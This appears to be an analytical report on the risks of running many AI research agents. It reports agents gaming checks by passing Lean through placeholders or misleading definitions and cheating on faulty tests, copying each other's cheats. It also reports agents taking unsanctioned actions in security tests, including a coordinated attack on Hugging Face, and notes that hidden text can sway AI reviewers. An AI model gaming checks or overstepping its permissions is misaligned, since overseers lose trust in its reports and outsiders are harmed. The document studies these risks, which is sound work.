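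Agents sometimes get past the checker without proving the intended result. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In a study by Vamshi and Yang (2026), an audit rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume a claim without proof. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, which exposes the placeholder but not a misleading definition. Such a definition changes what the theorem means, and the proof of the altered theorem may be valid.

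Proof checkers also depend on libraries of established results, and most fields outside mathematics have almost none. Researchers have begun to build them for parts of physics and chemistry. Even there, Lean can check only the mathematics, and people still need experiments to find out whether the assumptions describe the real system.

### How far AI reviewers help

AI reviewers can read far more than people can, and they can be useful even if they make mistakes, because human reviewers miss a lot too. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise three trials, led by Godlee, Baxt and Schroter, that tested human reviewers on manuscripts with deliberate flaws. On average, the reviewers found two of eight weaknesses in the first trial, about a third of ten major errors in the second, and 2.6 of nine in the third.

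AI reviewers seem most reliable when they can rerun or inspect something concrete. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found that automated verifiers with access to the execution logs caught nearly all the failures deliberately added to a set of computations, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. When Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had agents review 72 student projects, the agents reliably found technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a case in cryptography in which models found subtle flaws in an advanced proof while following a strict procedure for criticising their own work.

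An AI reviewer can also create work for people. In a 2026 study by Huang, an agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Someone then has to decide in each case whether the agent or the paper is wrong.

A review is less informative when the agents writing the papers have already used the same reviewer. Google's research system ScientistTwo (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) improved on the published method for 86 of 107 machine-learning problems. An AI reviewer that the system used during its work accepted 92% of the resulting papers, while a separate AI reviewer accepted 72%. The second reviewer may be stricter, but we would also expect this gap if the system had learned to satisfy the first. Human reviewers read 33 of the papers and judged them about as good as accepted papers written by people.

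Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding independent reviewers would. Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine language models shared so many errors that it was equivalent to about two independent votes. An attacker can also change an AI reviewer's verdict by hiding text in a submission.

AI is better at checking whether a result is new than at judging whether it matters. In a test by Liu and Zhai (2026), a search tool found every exact copy of an earlier claim, nearly all of the paraphrases, and about three quarters of the claims whose parts were spread over several papers. Such a tool could have saved much of the time that mathematicians spent on Aletheia's rediscoveries, although it can't find papers outside its index. No equivalent test exists for importance, partly because experts often disagree about which results matter.

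Gusev and Bernal Neira propose randomly auditing the results that agents have accepted, publishing the error rates, and repeating the audit whenever the models change. Each field could then decide which kinds of result to accept without human review. For the 45 potential papers, auditing 15 would take 45 working days, and even if all 15 were sound, up to six of the other 30 could still be seriously flawed. Auditing would be more worthwhile for a larger collection, because the sample needed for a given precision hardly grows with the size of the collection.

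## How likely is a rare harmful outcome across many runs?

An audit can catch a flawed result before anyone relies on it, but it can't undo damage an agent did while producing it. A laboratory that discards a useless proof loses only what it spent on the run. Rejecting an agent's output won't restore a stranger's files that the agent deleted, or take back a dangerous finding that other people have already read.

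Selecting the best result is much less useful against harm than against poor quality. Even if the value of a batch depends only on its best result, the harm done during the runs depends on all of them, including those whose output nobody opens.

### How a small risk adds up

Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming someone outside the laboratory, and the runs are independent.

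| Runs | Expected number of harmful runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |

A laboratory that first tested this system 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no harm. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a risk of up to 0.3% per run, or about 30 harmful runs in the next 10,000.

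It would take about 30,000 runs with no harmful outcome to show with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. With a spending limit of $300 per run, as in FrontierMath Erdős, they would cost up to $9 million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A query that gets a harmless reply 99 times may get a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a particular query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A thousand test queries may produce no harmful replies and still differ enormously in their elicitation probabilities for harmful behaviour.

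Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include worse ones. To forecast how much worse, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. If the highest scores behave like those of a distribution in the Gumbel family, then at high values of ψ

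ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ b − a × ψ

where a and b are constants. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment of n queries, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n, and convert the score there back to a probability.

For example, suppose the worst 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the share falls tenfold, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold drop. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

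Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, larger than these percentages suggest. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a lognormal curve to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time.

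Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out replies that give the same information in different words. A smaller experiment looked for a key term anywhere in the reply. In 75% of cases, the researchers correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Another test covered harmful choices by the model itself, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The queries were 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, like those a developer might give a sales or medical assistant. When none of the test instructions had made the harmful answer more likely than not, forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the lognormal method. Answers to such questions may be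 weak evidence of what an agent does during a long task.

The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries. That assumption fails if people learn which requests work, or start using the model for something new. The experiments also only covered deployments up to a thousand times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during a deployment to estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk. This would partly account for changes in use.

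The cost of repeated runs is a bigger obstacle for research agents. Running each of 1,000 research tasks 100 times to estimate how often it goes wrong would take 100,000 runs. Even then, a task that goes wrong well below 1% of the time would usually show no failures in its 100 runs.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed to measure how risky a single query is. They first showed that testing one reply per request can miss much of the risk. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models that had been trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74% got at least one harmful reply when it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness. For Olmo-3-7B,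 the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another language model judged those replies, and it may have flagged some harmless ones as harmful. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, 63% of safe requests would appear to have produced at least one harmful reply across 10,000 replies. A search for rare harm therefore needs a checker whose false positives are rarer than the harm.

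To avoid needing thousands of replies, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. They sample from this version and then correct for having done so. Each harmful reply x gets a weight

w(x) = probability that the original model writes x / probability that the unsafe version writes x

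The estimated risk is the sum of the weights of the harmful replies, divided by the total number of replies.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time. Out of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. If their weights average 0.0002, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which equals the true rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would produce no harmful ones 95% of the time.

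In tests, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies, and could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The comparison is least reliable for the rarest harms, because the ordinary estimates came from 10,000 replies, in which a 1 in 10,000 harm appears only once on average.

Importance sampling works badly if the unsafe version rarely makes the original model's mistakes. The few replies that contain those mistakes then have very large weights, and most samples include none of these replies, so the estimate is usually too low. To reduce this problem, the researchers mix in some of the original model's behaviour, or let the unsafe version write only the start of each reply.

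Rewording a request can change the estimated risk of a harmful reply by more than sampling error does. In one study, another model paraphrased each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated risk for Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor guide to the risk users will encounter.

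Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because the split was random, so different wordings of the same request could fall in both groups, and because the larger group was only about 2.3 times the size of the smaller one.

Laboratories could combine the two methods, using importance sampling to measure each test query and Jones and colleagues' line to extrapolate. But Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal workings, and they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. In a long agent run, the ratios for all the steps are multiplied. If the ratio is 0.9 at each step, the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003, so a few runs could easily dominate the estimate.

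### Same average, larger clusters

The calculations so far treat harmful events as independent. Suppose instead that 10,000 runs come in groups that share a cause of failure, so that either all the runs in a group do harm or none do. If each run still has a 1 in 10,000 risk, the expected number of harmful runs is one, whatever the group size.

| How the 10,000 runs fail | Expected number of harmful runs | Chance of at least one | Average number if any occur |
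|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| In groups of 100 | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| All together | 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

When failures are correlated, any one batch of runs is less likely to include harm, but the harm is far larger when it occurs. Correlation also weakens the evidence from tests that found no harmful outcomes. If runs fail in groups of 100, 1,000 clean runs count as only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the risk rises from 0.3% to 26%.

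Harmful outcomes that occur together can be worse than scattered ones, even when the total is the same. A laboratory that notices one harmful run can stop the rest, but it may have no time to react if a thousand agents fail at once. The people affected may also cope much better with one incident a month than with a hundred on the same day.

Copies of a model can fail together because they share something, such as a flawed instruction, or because they influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found both causes in 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

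One sentence in the agents' shared instructions was enough to make cheating common. When lone agents were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated among agents who worked in teams without that instruction and had no earlier work to look at.

Agents also copied each other's cheating. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap could come from the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads others to cheat too. When Vaid controlled what agents saw, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 sessions and reported the faulty test each time.

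A cheat could still lead other agents to cheat after it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code. In each network, one agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of a network's other 191 agents, or about 57, were cheating. The spread depended heavily on the problem. On a second one, no agent cheated in 3,055 sessions.

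Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues saw a similar failure in their 2026 case study of cheating and whistleblowing in research swarms. According to Vaid, some of their agents reported a cheat to the group but lacked the tools to stop it spreading.

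These experiments concern cheating on a faulty test, which is much less serious than attacking someone's computer, so the percentages don't measure how often agents do real damage. But the experiments show that a rate measured on isolated agents may not apply to agents that share their work. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family, since a copy may fail in the same way. It also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents easy to limit so far.

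### Two incidents in July 2026

Clustered events are hard to turn into a rate, as two security incidents show. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI has found no evidence that these actions caused real harm.

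| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate was 8%, but it differed greatly between models. For Mythos 5 it was 21%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. The five other models had no harmful outcomes, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7% for their combined rate.

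But the runs were probably not independent. If the 17 actions by Mythos 5 had been spread at random across its 43 runs, they would have affected about 14 runs, and only rarely as few as the nine they did affect. AISI says that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and that later agents used material an earlier one had left behind. A mistake in the instructions also made some runs look impossible to solve by legitimate means. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty about Mythos 5.

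In the second, much larger incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a difficult cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them made contact on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount.

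The 700 agents that took part in the attack were 58% of those on the board. They would be 3.5% of all the agents launched if there were 20,000, and 0.8% if there were 90,000. These figures don't measure how likely an agent working alone would have been to join such an attack, because the agents were in contact. The 700 participants count as one event in an estimate of how often attacks like this will happen.

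Neither incident can be used to estimate how often agents take unsanctioned actions in ordinary research. Both occurred in cybersecurity tests, where agents were trying to break into something, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards. But the incidents do show that, under some conditions, unsanctioned actions can be common enough to appear in a few hundred runs.

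### Dangerous findings

A run can also go as planned and produce a finding that is dangerous to publish, such as a cheap way to make a weapon. Checking for correctness doesn't help, because a better verifier makes it more likely that a dangerous method in the released set works.

The laboratory can check findings for danger before releasing them. If 1 in 10,000 findings is dangerous and a separate safety screen catches 90% of those, the chance of releasing at least one dangerous finding among 10,000 falls from 63% to about 10%. This assumes that nobody steals the withheld findings and that the screen can detect dangers that may not be obvious even to experts.

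The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it can't put a ball back once drawn. In this analogy, running thousands of research attempts at once means drawing balls faster.

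The absence of a civilisation-ending outcome so far is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks, because nobody would be left to observe the record if one had happened. People can still learn something from near misses and smaller disasters.

One objection to comparing research to a blind draw is that researchers choose their fields and often know roughly what a discovery could be used for. Ten thousand attempts in combinatorics carry a very different risk from ten thousand in virology, so the number of attempts alone is a poor measure of danger. However, a question that seems harmless can still lead to a harmful discovery, and research becomes more like a blind draw as people supervise the choice of questions less.

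Another objection is that a ball's colour depends on what else people have drawn. A method for making a virus is less dangerous if vaccines already exist, and a software flaw does little damage once developers have fixed it. Faster research could therefore reduce the danger if defences arrive first. Bostrom's definition allows for this because it concerns what a technology does by default, but the urn metaphor suggests that each invention is safe or deadly on its own. But defences take time to deploy, while a harmful method may work immediately.

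Someone else might also soon draw the same ball. One laboratory's restraint would then only delay the discovery, though the delay may be valuable if people use it to prepare. Bostrom considered far stronger policing and global governance as ways to stabilise a vulnerable world, but governments could abuse such powers and cause serious harm themselves.

Nobody can estimate the share of black balls from a record that contains none. The hypothesis is therefore much more useful as a reason to screen certain fields more strictly than as a way to calculate how many attempts to run.

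### When the worst outcome should limit the number of runs

For ordinary accidents, a laboratory can treat risk as part of the price of a run. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed results, the best number of attempts was b/c, where b is the average value of an attempt and c its cost. If each run also has a chance p of causing damage worth L, the best number becomes

N = b / (c + pL)

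With b at $10,000 and c at $100, a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 million in damage adds $100 to the expected cost of each run and halves the best number of runs from 100 to 50. If the damage were $100 million, the added cost would be $10,000 per run, and only a single run would break even on average.

This calculation uses the average loss, so it makes sense when the laboratory knows the risk fairly well and can pay for the damage. It is unsuitable if the loss is permanent, since no later success makes up for an extinct species or an engineered epidemic. It also understates the danger if outsiders bear losses that the laboratory leaves out of L. If the size of the damage follows a power law with a tail index of 1 or less, the average depends almost entirely on the largest loss anyone thinks possible.

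In those cases, the laboratory can set a limit δ on the chance that the worst outcome happens at all. When δ is small, the number of independent runs should be at most about δ/p. If the only evidence is n clean tests, the rule of three gives p ≤ 3/n, so a batch of N runs needs roughly

n = 3N/δ

clean tests. With a limit of 1%, a batch of 10,000 runs needs three million. The limit should also cover the whole programme, because fifty batches that each carry a 1% risk have a 39% chance of producing at least one disaster.

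A laboratory can rarely run that many tests, so it has to make the worst outcome less bad or physically harder to reach. It can cut agents off from the internet, keep them away from laboratory equipment, or refuse to run certain tasks. These measures work even when nobody knows p, as long as the barriers hold.

Running attempts in stages limits the damage from accidents that are serious but bearable. If each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, 10,000 runs at once produce ten accidents on average. A laboratory that runs 100 at a time, and stops for good after the first stage with an accident, can expect only about one. This works only if the laboratory notices the accident before the next stage begins. In AISI's case, the unsanctioned activity started on 25 July and the security team detected it three days later.

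Taken literally, a rule that considers only the worst outcome would forbid almost all research, because someone can imagine nearly any experiment leading to a catastrophe. It would also ignore the people who die of diseases the research might have cured. The rule therefore needs a threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be before it counts, but existing tests can't measure that likelihood well for the rarest harms.
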